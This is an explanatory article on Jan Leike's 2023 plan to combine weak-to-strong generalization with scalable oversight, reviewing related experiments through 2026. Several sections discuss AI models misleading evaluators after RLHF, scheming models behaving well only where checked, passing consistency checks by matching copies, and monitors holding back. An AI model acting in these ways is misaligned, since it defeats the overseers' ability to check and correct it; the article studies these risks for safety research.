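# Jan Leike's 2023 plan to combine weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight

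## The supervision problem and OpenAI's 2023 experiment

Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization are two approaches to supervising AI systems that are more capable than their human supervisors. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, proposed several ways to use them together in a December 2023 post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. The post accompanied an experiment by the same team in which small language models supervised much larger ones. OpenAI dissolved the team five months later, but work on the plan's components continued elsewhere.

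### What human feedback depends on

In 2023, developers steered language models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's responses and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

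The raters' judgment is the only source of information about quality in this loop. The method works very well when raters can tell a good output from a bad one, but otherwise training rewards whatever looks good to them. If a future system writes a million lines of complicated code, no rater will be able to tell whether it is safe to run.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a mild version of this failure. Evaluators judged outputs from the same model before and after RLHF, with three minutes to check an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to check a program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70%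 with another. After RLHF, the models cherry-picked or made up supporting evidence, and they wrote faulty programs that still passed the few tests the evaluators tried. The evaluators lacked time rather than expertise, and the models were small, so the experiment only approximates the case that worried OpenAI. Still, ordinary RLHF produced misleading models without anyone intending it.

### The Superalignment team's aim

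OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023, under Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and gave it four years and 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research with little human help. It would then run this system at large scale to work out how to align stronger systems, rather than try to align a vastly superhuman system directly. OpenAI still pursues a broader form of this goal. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

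The supervision problem arises at the first step, because someone has to judge the automated researcher's work, and human experts disagree about what good alignment research is. When Filan raised this in the 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike accepted the point but said that recognizing a good research idea is still much easier than having one. He put the chance that some version of the plan would succeed at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier.

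### Better supervision, or better use of weak supervision

Scalable oversight methods strengthen human supervision, usually with AI help, so that people can judge work they could not judge alone. Leike's post draws on three of these methods.

- **Recursive reward modeling (RRM)** comes from Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*: people train AI assistants on human feedback, then use those assistants to help evaluate the next, harder task. Someone judging an AI-written fantasy novel, for instance, would have assistants to summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop.
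- **Debate** comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*: two AI systems argue opposite sides in short turns, and a weaker judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that a judge who could not answer the question alone can still follow it when one side exposes a flaw in the other's case.
- **Task decomposition** breaks a hard task into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones again, until the pieces are simple enough to supervise directly. The system then assembles its answer to the whole task from the pieces.

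Much of this depends on the assumption that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compared this to a well-known class of computer science problems. For example, known algorithms can take exponentially long to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They also noted that the assumption fails for a yes-or-no answer without an explanation, which is no easier to check than to give. They left open whether one assistant's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. Results so far are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% but brought weaker AI judges no comparable gain in most settings.

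Weak-to-strong generalization (W2SG) means training a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor, without trying to improve the supervisor, so that the model performs better than the supervisor. The model would copy the supervisor's mistakes if it learned the labels perfectly, but it may do better because a large pretrained model does not need the supervisor to teach it the task. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably already has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of its abilities to use, and rough labels may be enough for that. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to use the full ability it already has.

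### The method

No superhuman model existed in 2023 for people to supervise. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore moved the whole problem down a level and put a small model in the human's place. For each task they did the following:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. They had the weak supervisor label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included. Its answers are the weak labels.
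3. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task with perfect supervision.

The result is a single number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels gets 1. The researchers could establish the ceiling only because they had the correct answers, which nobody would have on the tasks that motivate the work.

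The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. Their pretraining compute spanned about seven orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

### Language tasks and chess

Burns and colleagues first used 22 standard language datasets, covering topics including ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, and converted every task to a choice between two answers. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case, and larger students recovered more of the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, plain fine-tuning gave a median PGR of about 25%.

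One change raised that figure to nearly 80%. In plain fine-tuning, the student's target on each example is the weak label. The confidence loss replaces it with a blend:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor assigns a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student's prediction leans towards true. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training then pushes the student towards its own prediction and away from the supervisor's. α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student has some time to learn the task from the weak labels before its own predictions outweigh them.

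OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), reported that GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor now performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. That is a large gain from a small change, but it depends on the task and the models. The rounding step requires knowing roughly what share of the answers should be "true", so it suits tasks with a handful of possible answers and not open-ended ones. The loss also helped little, or did some harm, when supervisor and student were close in size. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, later ran the experiment with two small public models and found the same pattern, with students beating their supervisors on all 21 language datasets that left any gap to recover. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of them, which is only weak evidence of a real effect (p = 0.135).

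Results were more mixed in chess, where models had to find the best move in puzzles from the website Lichess. PGR could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, which is a problem for a method meant for very wide gaps. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

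In bootstrapping, the smallest model supervises a somewhat larger one, which then labels new puzzles for a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. With two intermediate models, puzzle accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off without them. In early trials, the same procedure gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modeling.

### Reward modeling

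The last setting used the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students recovered roughly 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20% even with a supervisor close to them in size. The confidence loss did not work on this data either. Fine-tuning the student first on the text of the conversations, without the human ratings, added about 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, but Burns and colleagues called this cheating because they needed the correct labels to find that moment.

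Burns, Izmailov and colleagues did not know why reward modeling went so much worse than the language tasks. In the 2024 conference version of their paper, they suggested that pretraining may not make people's preferences between chat responses readily available to a model. The gain from extra training on the conversations fits that explanation but does not prove it.

This result matters most for Leike's plan because many of the combinations in his post use W2SG to train a strong reward model, which then supplies the training signal for the system that does the actual work. The plan does not need a model that does well on sentiment classification. With a PGR of 10%, the strong reward model is barely better than its weak supervisor, so the W2SG step adds very little.

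A reward model also has to stay accurate during reinforcement learning, which is harder than being accurate on a fixed test set. Reinforcement learning searches for outputs that score well, so it tends to find the reward model's errors. Leike and colleagues showed an example in Atari games in 2018, when an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned ever higher scores from that model while its real game score collapsed. Burns and colleagues stopped before the reinforcement learning step, and Leike acknowledged in the post that the team had not yet studied how W2SG models hold up under it.

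The 10% figure calls for some caution because the "correct" labels in this setting were the preferences of ordinary human raters. The test therefore measured how well a large model could recover those preferences from a small model's guesses at them. A strong model could do better or worse at judging work that people cannot judge, which the test did not cover.

### Imitating the supervisor's errors

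Weak-to-strong generalization (W2SG) works only if the student doesn't fully learn to imitate its supervisor's labels, because a perfect copy of the supervisor would have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. Burns and colleagues found that, with plain fine-tuning, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have learned some of the errors. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Larger students copied errors less than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to do so.

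How much a student copies its supervisor's errors depends on the kind of errors. When the researchers flipped labels at random in a simplified version of the setup, students did far better than their labels, because random noise has no pattern to learn. At the opposite extreme, they made copying easy by adding a sentence to every question that gave away the supervisor's answer. Average PGR across the language tasks dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to about 0.05 with the confidence loss.

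That result gives weight to imitation saliency, the first of two differences that Burns and colleagues named between their experiment and the real problem. Pretraining on human text makes a model very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, but it gives a large model no such practice at predicting a small model's errors. A superhuman model may therefore be able to copy its human supervisors much more easily than any student in the experiment could copy its supervisor, so the 2023 figures may be too high.

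They called the second difference pretraining leakage. The pretraining data probably contained many of the test tasks in some form, since the internet is full of simple science questions with good human answers. Abilities beyond the human level would have no such examples in the training data, so they may be harder to elicit. As a partial check, the researchers took image models pretrained without any labels and supervised them with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the stronger of the two students reached 64.2%, and that student's ceiling was 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. The weaker student recovered about 58% of a smaller gap. So W2SG does not depend entirely on leakage, at least for recognizing objects in pictures.

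Imitation saliency had no comparable check, because every supervisor in the main experiments was a model. Burns and colleagues suggested checking it by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models of the day, but left this to future work.

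## What Leike proposed in December 2023

Burns and colleagues released their results on 14 December 2023. Leike published *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* within a week. Mowshowitz (2023) had replied to it by 21 December in *AI #43*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI. The post briefly outlines how W2SG might fit into OpenAI's alignment plans and contains no new experiments.

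Leike argued that either scalable oversight or weak-to-strong generalization could solve the supervision problem alone if it worked perfectly. Perfect oversight would let people judge every output correctly, and perfect generalization would make that unnecessary. In practice, he expected developers to use both, and thought the best way to combine them would depend on engineering details.

Burns and colleagues also called weak-to-strong generalization (W2SG) and scalable oversight complementary. Scalable oversight usually exploits some structure in the task, which W2SG doesn't need. In an appendix on how W2SG fits into alignment, they listed it alongside RLHF, scalable oversight and adversarial training as a way to align the first automated researcher. They did not work out how to combine these techniques.

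### Eight combinations

Leike listed eight ways to do so. In the table, the "working model" is the one that carries out tasks.

| Combination | Model trained | Training signal | Where each method enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM + W2SG | Strongest model as reward model, then the working model | Human preferences given with AI help, then the reward model's scores | RRM improves the labels; W2SG trains the reward model on them |
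| Debate + W2SG | Strongest model as a judge of debates | Human verdicts on debates | Debate informs the verdicts; W2SG extends them to new debates |
| Task decomposition + W2SG | Reward model for the smallest subtasks | Human preferences | Decomposition produces the subtasks; W2SG trains the reward model that supervises them |
| Oversight on top of W2SG | Working model | Human demonstrations or RLHF | W2SG makes the model strong; the model then takes part in scalable oversight |
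| W2SG on top of oversight | Working model | Scalable oversight, then W2SG | The same two methods in the opposite order |
| W2SG where oversight is unavailable | Working model | Scalable oversight on some tasks, generalization on the rest | Each method covers different tasks |
| W2SG for validation | Working model | Scalable oversight | Oversight trains the model; a W2SG reward model evaluates it |
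| RRM for validation | Working model | Scores from a W2SG reward model | W2SG supplies the scores; people look for problems with the model as their assistant |

Splitting the work by task would mean using W2SG where judging an answer is no easier than producing it, where labels are very scarce, or where situations after a model's release differ from those in its training. Leike noted that this last problem is quite different from learning from a weak supervisor, though similar techniques might help.

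### RRM and W2SG step by step

Suppose developers want a model to write secure software, and the programs have become too complicated for a rater to check alone. RRM + W2SG would then work like this:

1. The working model writes two programs for the same request.
2. A rater compares them with the help of an AI assistant, which points out possible security holes, and picks the better one.
3. Developers collect many such choices. Some are wrong, because the rater and the assistant both missed a flaw.
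4. Developers fine-tune their strongest model on these choices with the best W2SG technique they have. They hope it learns which program is more secure, rather than which one a rater with this assistant would pick.
5. That model becomes the reward model, and reinforcement learning trains the working model to write programs that it scores highly.

Suppose, for illustration, that raters choose correctly 60% of the time alone and 70% with the assistant, and that the strong model would reach 90% if trained on correct labels. With a PGR of 0.5, the reward model reaches 75% from unaided labels and 80% from aided ones. The assistant alone adds 10 points and W2SG alone adds 15, but together they add only 20, because better labels leave a smaller gap to recover. With a PGR of 0.1, about what Burns and colleagues measured on reward modeling, the combination reaches 72%, and 10 of the 12 points gained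 come from the assistant.

The example also assumes that PGR stays the same as the labels improve, but it may not. An assistant removes the errors that are easy to spot. The remaining errors are those that the rater and the assistant both tend to make, so they may follow a pattern that the strong model can learn.

Mowshowitz raised a broader version of this worry about Debate + W2SG. He expected the strong model to learn what would win a debate in front of human judges rather than what is true, and he expected the same problem with any realistic set of human feedback. He thought even a few labeling errors would teach the model something like "what the graders accept", which would diverge from the truth on unfamiliar tasks. The 2023 experiment doesn't settle this, because its test questions resembled the training questions and its supervisors were small models rather than people.

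### The leap of faith

Leike wrote that he was "not a fan" of taking what he called a "leap of faith on generalization". On tasks that people can't evaluate, developers would have results from other settings and perhaps a few extremely expensive checks, but would otherwise have to trust the model. Leike expected a superhuman model to understand when developers were relying on trust, which would make it a natural moment for the model to turn on them.

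Leike suggested that developers could train the working model with scalable oversight and use a weak-to-strong generalization (W2SG) reward model only to validate it. If the two models disagreed about an output, people could investigate. This would help even if the W2SG model were sometimes wrong, as long as it didn't share the working model's errors.

Developers could also use W2SG to reduce the number of labels they need. Scalable oversight is slow and expensive if each judgment requires a person, several assistants and a long discussion. With W2SG, a model might learn from a thousand such judgments what would otherwise take many more. This is a much smaller leap in generalization, because people could still judge a random sample of the new cases with the same procedure. Finally, developers could train with W2SG but check the result with other methods they trust, such as scalable oversight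 or interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

A W2SG reward model also doesn't need to be as reliable for validation, or for reducing the number of human labels needed, as it does for reinforcement learning, which tends to find the reward model's errors. Those errors are likely to occur where the human labels were wrong, which is where people are least able to notice them.

How well W2SG models withstand optimization was still an open question, which Burns and colleagues listed as future work. In their appendix, they describe a range of outcomes. Ideally, the ability that W2SG elicits would be robust enough to serve as a reward model. At the other extreme, people might only be able to question the model by hand and use its answers to develop something more robust. They assume either that W2SG can produce concepts that withstand heavy optimization or that alignment needs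 only a little optimization.

### Consistency checks

Leike also wanted models to tell the truth when nobody can check the answer. His idea was to compare a model's claims with as many other things as possible, because each comparison makes a lie harder to keep up. He gave seven examples:

- **Task decomposition:** the model's answer to a whole task should match what it gets by solving the parts separately and combining them.
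- **RRM:** its behavior should match its own explanations, critiques and other statements.
- **Cross-examination:** it should give matching answers to different versions of a question, especially if it can't carry information from one to the next.
- **W2SG:** its claims should match those of copies of itself trained with W2SG on human labels.
- **Interpretability:** its claims should fit what researchers understand about its internal workings.
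- **Logic and probability:** its statements should obey the rules of both. It shouldn't give an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening.
- **Written principles:** its behavior should fit its own reading of high-level instructions, such as "love humanity".

A model that passed all of the checks would either be truthful or be "an incredibly consistent liar". Each check makes consistent lying harder, and Leike argued that enough checks would make it too hard for the best models.

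This argument is weaker if the checks miss the same lies. Suppose each check catches half of all lies. If they fail independently, the probability that a lie gets past all seven is (1/2)⁷, or less than 1%. If they all miss the same half, seven checks are no better than one. Leike's argument doesn't need full independence, but each new check has to make lying harder in a way the others don't. Several of his checks compare the model with itself or with a copy, so a false story that every copy would tell could pass most of them. Interpretability differs most from the rest because it uses the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Burns and colleagues warned that alignment plans that look different often depend on heavily correlated assumptions, and the same could be true of these checks.

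Consistency also doesn't imply truth, since a model that sincerely believes something false could pass every check. A model might also pass by reporting what well-informed people would say instead of what it believes, a failure that Burns and colleagues discussed. It wouldn't have to invent an elaborate lie, because human opinion is already fairly coherent and pretraining makes models good at predicting it. The ability needed to deceive consistently may therefore be lower than Leike's argument implies, unless interpretability can distinguish such answers from reports of what the model believes.

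Mowshowitz agreed that consistency is often easier to check than truth and that more checks help. But he objected that the checks also select for systems that pass them without being truthful. For instance, a model might detect that a case is unusual, predict that its copies will miss this, and answer as if it were ordinary. Its false answer would then match theirs and pass the check. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training and using them only as tests, but this would be less effective if they kept adjusting the model until it passed.

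### The target of four orders of magnitude

Leike's techniques were meant for models that are generally superhuman but not superintelligent. He measured the difference in effective pretraining compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation. The techniques were aimed at models less than 4 orders of magnitude (10,000 times) beyond human level, while he put superintelligence at more than 10 orders of magnitude (10 billion times) beyond it. Techniques that worked in the lower range would be enough for the automated researcher that was to work on superintelligence.

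Leike acknowledged that aligning superintelligence might be too hard for the automated researcher, or impossible. He still expected this approach to do at least as well as any human effort in the medium term, because developers could scale up an automated researcher far more easily than a group of people.

He thought that refinements of existing techniques could plausibly cover the 4 OOMs:

- Plain W2SG might provide 1 OOM.
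- The fact that evaluation is easier than generation should provide at least 1 to 2 OOMs.
- Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to cover the remaining 1 to 2 OOMs.

Some evidence supports the figure for evaluation. In experiments with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, the company's general pool of raters showed a gap of about 2 to 3 orders of magnitude between their ability to write good answers and their ability to judge them. Leike's estimate for superhuman models is more cautious, which seems sensible because customers' requests to InstructGPT were very different from alignment research.

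It is less clear that the three gains can be added together. Scalable oversight already relies on evaluation being easier than generation, so the sum may count some of the same advantage twice. The sum is valid only if the 1 to 2 OOMs for oversight are what AI assistants add to the judgment of a person working alone. Leike also suggested that 4 OOMs might correspond to two or three rounds of RRM. By that estimate, RRM accounts for all 4 OOMs, and each round already includes the advantage of easier evaluation. The OOM from W2SG may not be separate either, since better supervision leaves less for W2SG to recover, as in the example of the secure programs.

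Leike called the 4-OOM figure a rough educated guess and pretraining compute a pretty imperfect measure of ability. He added that models have a different mix of skills from people. GPT-4 would beat anyone at a trivia quiz but lose to most educated people at arithmetic. Developers had no good way to control this mix. By the time a model outperforms human alignment researchers at every relevant task, it will probably be far ahead of them at many, and might be more than 4 OOMs beyond human level.

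Burns and colleagues assumed the same 4 OOMs in their example of the gap their plan would have to bridge. They also assumed that progress would be gradual enough for somewhat superhuman models to finish the alignment work before superintelligence arrived. Mowshowitz particularly doubted that progress would be this gradual. He thought the target placed unjustified faith in scaling laws, and in human-level systems not improving themselves or their successors much faster than the growth in compute would suggest.

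The estimate also assumes that evaluation is easier than generation in alignment research. Leike claimed this in the interview with Filan and in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. In the post he gave W2SG as an example, saying that he probably wouldn't have come up with the idea, but that the team quickly saw it was worth pursuing once Collin Burns proposed it. Mowshowitz thought the assumption was wrong, but admitted that he hadn't found a convincing way to explain why. The W2SG example is weak evidence, because it shows that researchers can recognize a promising idea, not that they can tell whether a finished method is safe. It also leaves out good ideas that they wrongly dismissed. Leike hoped that W2SG and scalable oversight together would eventually help with those too.

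### One research direction

By 18 December, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) had published a similar proposal, *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in response to the OpenAI paper. They argued that researchers should treat the two approaches as a single research direction, mix them freely, and compare any method that uses one with methods that use the other or both. *Is weak-to-strong generalization an alignment technique?* (2025) later pointed out that weak-to-strong generalization would arguably count as scalable oversight under broader definitions of the term.

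One of their hybrids resembles Leike's RRM + W2SG. A rater compares two responses using a model's critiques and records how confident they are in their choice. Developers then train a reward model only on the confident choices, or on all of them with an added incentive to make confident predictions. In their other example, a person splits a task into parts and gives them to copies of a weaker model. Developers train a stronger model to imitate the person and the copies working together, but add random noise to the labels in the hope that it learns something more robust than exact imitation.

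Leike did not specify in his post how to find the best combination. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed two tests that apply to both approaches. If the models aren't deliberately deceptive, researchers can use sandwiching, in which they choose a field where correct answers exist, hide those answers, and see which method performs best without them. If the models may be scheming (secretly working against their developers), one team builds versions of the model that try to defeat a method, and another team has to show that the method still works.

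W2SG does poorly in the scheming case because it depends on a model generalizing as intended, and a scheming model can behave well where people can check and differently elsewhere. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought the adversarial test might be too harsh on W2SG methods that analyze a model's internals, because the attacking team can shape those internals in ways a real schemer probably couldn't. They still didn't see how anyone could gain much confidence that W2SG works on scheming models, though they didn't consider this fatal. A commenter on the post expected no W2SG method to pass such a test, but thought some scalable oversight methods would. This weakness is a serious problem for combinations that rely on a W2SG reward model, since Leike's leap of faith concerns this kind of model. Burns and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that purely pretrained models would not be deceptive.

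Radhakrishnan and colleagues also questioned which kind of generalization researchers should aim for. They would train a model on hard tasks that people can evaluate well and hope it generalizes to another field, rather than train it on easy tasks and hope it generalizes to harder ones. For example, they suspected that designing secure cryptography might be as hard as alignment research, and that people evaluate it better mainly because they have worked on it for longer. A model trained in such a field with strong supervision would only have to generalize its good behavior to a new subject. Researchers could also run sandwiching tests in these fields on the same models they planned to use.

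This approach still requires some faith, because a scheming model could distinguish cryptography from alignment research and behave well only in cryptography. It also depends on how similar the fields are. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought generalizing from cryptography to another part of computer science would be manageable, but agreed that generalizing to population ethics would probably be harder than generalizing from easy to hard tasks. They expected that developers would eventually need both kinds of generalization, but that the harder tasks could wait until AI had contributed a lot of safety research.

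They also explained why researchers could hardly test the two approaches together in 2023. Scalable oversight needs a weaker model that can at least follow basic instructions, for example to judge a debate or use a critique. Weak-to-strong generalization is most interesting when the strong model is much more capable than the weak one. The best models of the time were barely capable enough for scalable oversight, so any much weaker model was too weak for it. OpenAI's GPT-2-level supervisor could label examples, but it was far too weak to benefit from an assistant's critique.

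## Tests of the parts after the team's dissolution, 2024 and 2025

Leike and Ilya Sutskever both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then disbanded the Superalignment team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Six sources told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received anything close to the promised 20% of computing power, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more chips. One of them said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. A 2026 New Yorker investigation, summarized by Tech Brew, put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the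 company's oldest hardware.

Leike moved to Anthropic, where his new team also aimed to align an automated alignment researcher. It worked on scalable oversight, W2SG and robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Fortune (2024) reported that by August, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on the 2023 experiment, had also left OpenAI. OpenAI has continued with the oversight half of the plan. In December 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) described automated code review as a check on coding agents that write more code than people can thoroughly review.

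### A critic for code

Two scalable oversight experiments from Leike's time at OpenAI came out in the summer of 2024. In the first, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family to point out faults in code. This model, CriticGPT, is the kind of assistant that a rater would use in RRM + W2SG. They trained it as follows:

1. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT and added a subtle bug, preferably one that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
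2. They wrote down what the bug was, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. They knew about the bug, so they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.
3. The researchers used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. People working with the critic wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did alone.

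In his July 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike roughly extrapolated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times the pretraining compute to miss as few planted bugs. That is about 1.5 orders of magnitude, within the 1 to 2 that his 2023 estimate had left for scalable oversight or other techniques to cover.

The agreement between these numbers means little. As Leike pointed out, the 30x figure comes from planted bugs of the kind the critic had trained on. On ChatGPT's natural mistakes, the same version of the critic could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT, though it beat a ChatGPT model trained with similar resources. The figure also compares one critic with another, whereas Leike's estimate was about how capable a model people could supervise, which depends on whether critiques improve human judgment.

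McAleese and colleagues tested this with hard programming problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. They did slightly better with critiques, but the difference could have been noise. Leike called the result a "resounding 'maybe'", while the paper described the experiments as broadly negative. The researchers suspected that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get each pair of solutions but hadn't given the critic comparable compute. A stronger critic might do better, but reinforcement learning creates a similar imbalance when it searches through many outputs for ones that score well.

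They also warned that a critic can remove some human biases and introduce consistent new ones. In RRM + W2SG, the strong model might learn the new biases.

### The prover-verifier game

In the second experiment, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024) trained a strong model to solve grade-school math problems with known answers in a way that a weaker one could check. The strong model, or prover, played one of two roles. The "helpful" prover earned a high reward for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and the "sneaky" prover earned a high reward for wrong solutions that did. After each round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, including the sneaky prover's, and then trained a fresh prover against that verifier.

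The researchers compared the prover-verifier game with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. That produced the most accurate prover, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them. With solutions from the prover-verifier game, the contractors became faster and more accurate as training went on. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and more often correct. They were still correct less often than those of the prover trained only for accuracy, a gap the researchers called a legibility tax.

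Leike thought the tax might be avoidable. The prover had to reason and explain itself in the same text, but a model could first work out the answer in its own way and then write a clear solution, which the team hadn't tried. He was more impressed that training against a small model had helped people at all, because this suggested that researchers could run many oversight experiments with small models in place of human judges.

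The game worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's pretraining compute. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. Leike's plan had to cover the same gap of four orders of magnitude. The comparison is loose, because the failure may have come from poor training settings and because a person's abilities differ from those of a small model.

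Kirchner and colleagues also tested how well a weak evaluator withstands reinforcement learning, a step the 2023 experiment left out. They trained separate provers to exploit the verifiers, including some rewarded only for the verifier's score. Verifiers with 1/100 of the prover's compute resisted every attack for 8,000 training steps in every round after the first. Those with 1/1,000 remained exploitable until round four. Training on attempted deceptions therefore made the verifiers more robust, but it required correct answers. A W2SG reward model would learn only from weak labels, so its errors might be much harder to train away.

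*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) later tested debate under similar pressure. The researchers trained a model with rewards from an AI judge, which they weakened by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The judge's verdicts stayed most reliable when one debater spoke, the other replied and the first answered back. They were less reliable with a single reply and least reliable with no debate. Early trials with a normal judge showed no benefit from the extra turn, because that judge's verdicts were already reliable.

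### Does solving elicitation solve deception?

In the talk, Leike returned to the poor reward-modeling results of 2023. He took them as some evidence that ordinary RLHF won't scale, since human raters will eventually be weak supervisors. Strong models trained on their ratings might use much less than their full ability. He stressed that this was an analogy, because people differ from small models.

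A model that doesn't try its hardest seems less dangerous than one that deceives its developers. Leike nevertheless claimed that solving elicitation would largely solve deception too, or at least help a lot, and invited the audience to disagree. He gave three arguments:

- Developers use models as reward models and monitors. If bad behavior is easier to detect than to produce, a monitor that uses its full ability should catch an agent of similar size.
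- A model that puts all its ability into the assigned task has none left for plotting.
- Developers could deliberately train a model to deceive them, see how good it gets, and improve their defenses until they can catch it.

Leike conceded that a model could behave well on nearly every task while waiting for a rare opportunity to misbehave, but he said it would still have to use some capacity on each task to check for that opportunity. The check might use very little capacity, because recognizing an unusual situation can take far less effort than writing a secure program. Training for better programs might therefore do little to discourage the checking.

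The first two arguments also depend on developers being able to tell when elicitation has succeeded. On tasks that nobody can grade, developers have no ceiling to compare their results with. A deceptive model might also hold back as a monitor, especially if it is watching a copy of itself. The third argument is stronger because it doesn't require trusting the model. But the test may understate the danger if developers don't elicit the model's full ability to deceive.

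### Direct tests of the combination

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, tested the two methods together on a small scale. A chat model with 1.8 billion parameters labeled answers to science questions as correct or incorrect, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned from those labels. Untrained copies of the larger model assisted the smaller one. In one version, a copy gave it background information on each question, and in the other, two copies debated the answer.

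| Help for the weak model | Weak labels correct | Strong student correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Background information | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Background information, 11 runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% |
| Debate, one round | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |

Background information improved the labels by 7.3 percentage points but the student by only 2.2. One would expect this if better labels leave W2SG less to recover. A constant PGR of about 0.7 would produce these numbers if the student's ceiling were 89%. Sang and colleagues didn't include a ceiling model in this comparison, so the comparison can't show whether PGR stayed constant.

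Debate made the labels slightly worse. The debaters had no training in following instructions, and the small judge seemed to have trouble with the long arguments. When asked directly, it rejected the claim that organic chemistry is the study of hydrogen, but it accepted the claim after reading both sides. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had more success in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained the weak model on correct labels together with the debaters' arguments, so it could learn to use the arguments, and combined several such models to get more reliable labels. Strong students trained on these labels did better on OpenAI's language datasets. This supports combining debate with weak-to-strong generalization on language tasks, where generalization already worked fairly well, but not in reward modeling, where it was weakest.

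More accurate labels don't always produce a better student. In a separate experiment with GPT-2 models, Sang and colleagues combined weak supervisors in two ways. Labels that were 71.9% correct produced a student with 73.1% accuracy, while labels that were 71.4% correct produced one with 73.8%. These differences are small, but they fit the 2023 finding that the kind of errors matters as well as how many there are.

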